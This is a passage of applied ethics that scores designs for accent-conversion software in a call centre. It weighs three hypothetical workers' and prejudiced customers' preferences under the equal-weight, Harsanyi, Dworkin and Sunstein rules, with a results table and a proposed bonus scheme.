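If every preference counts equally, the employer should convert all three workers' accents, including Chetan's. Harsanyi's 1977 rule removes some of the prejudiced customers' 100 points. Suppose 40 of them come from malice, 30 from mistaken beliefs and 30 from simple dislike of the sound. The rule removes the 70 points that come from malice and mistaken beliefs but keeps the 30 that come from dislike. It also keeps the employer's 40, since the employer feels no malice. The total for converting Chetan's accent falls to −40.

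Dworkin's rule removes all 140 points for each worker if the customers' dislike of the accent depends on contempt for the people who speak that way. Goodin's arguments support the same result if the customers would disown their prejudice. A strict version of Sunstein's rule also removes Bharat's 60, because abuse led him to want the software.

The next table totals the results for four designs. "Always on" converts all three workers, "worker's choice" converts only Bharat, and "on when understanding fails" converts only Anil. A negotiated standard doesn't produce a sum, so the last row shows the likely outcome of the negotiation if workers have a real say.

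| Rule | Always on | Worker's choice | On when understanding fails | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference counts equally | 660 | 180 | 450 | 0 |
| Harsanyi's rule | 450 | 110 | 380 | 0 |
| Dworkin's rule | 240 | 40 | 310 | 0 |
| Sunstein's rule, applied strictly | 180 | −20 | 310 | 0 |
| Negotiated standard | Reject | Accept | Accept if Anil agrees | Accept if customers get other help |

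Turning the software on when a customer can't understand the worker ranks first or second under each of the four sums. If the employer decided about each worker separately, Chetan's accent would be converted only under the equal-weight rule. His total under that rule would rise from 30 to 170 if the number of prejudiced customers who call doubled. Under Dworkin's rule, it would stay at −110 however many called.

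"Always on" still scores highest of the four designs under Harsanyi's rule because it helps Anil and Bharat more than it hurts Chetan. If an employer converted only Anil's and Bharat's accents, the result would score 490 under Harsanyi's rule and 350 under Dworkin's, more than any of the four designs. It would score 30 points less than the best design under the equal-weight rule, and 20 less under the strict version of Sunstein's. Those 20 points are the loss to other speakers when Bharat uses the software. The strict rule counts that loss but not his relief at being insulted less.

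Anil would still rather leave the software off. His employer gains 60 points from his shorter calls and could spend 40 of them on a bonus for him. If the bonus is worth 40 points to Anil, he gains 10 points overall and has his own reason to turn on the software. The bonus should depend on a test showing that customers understand him better with the software on. A bonus based on satisfaction scores would put pressure on Chetan too.
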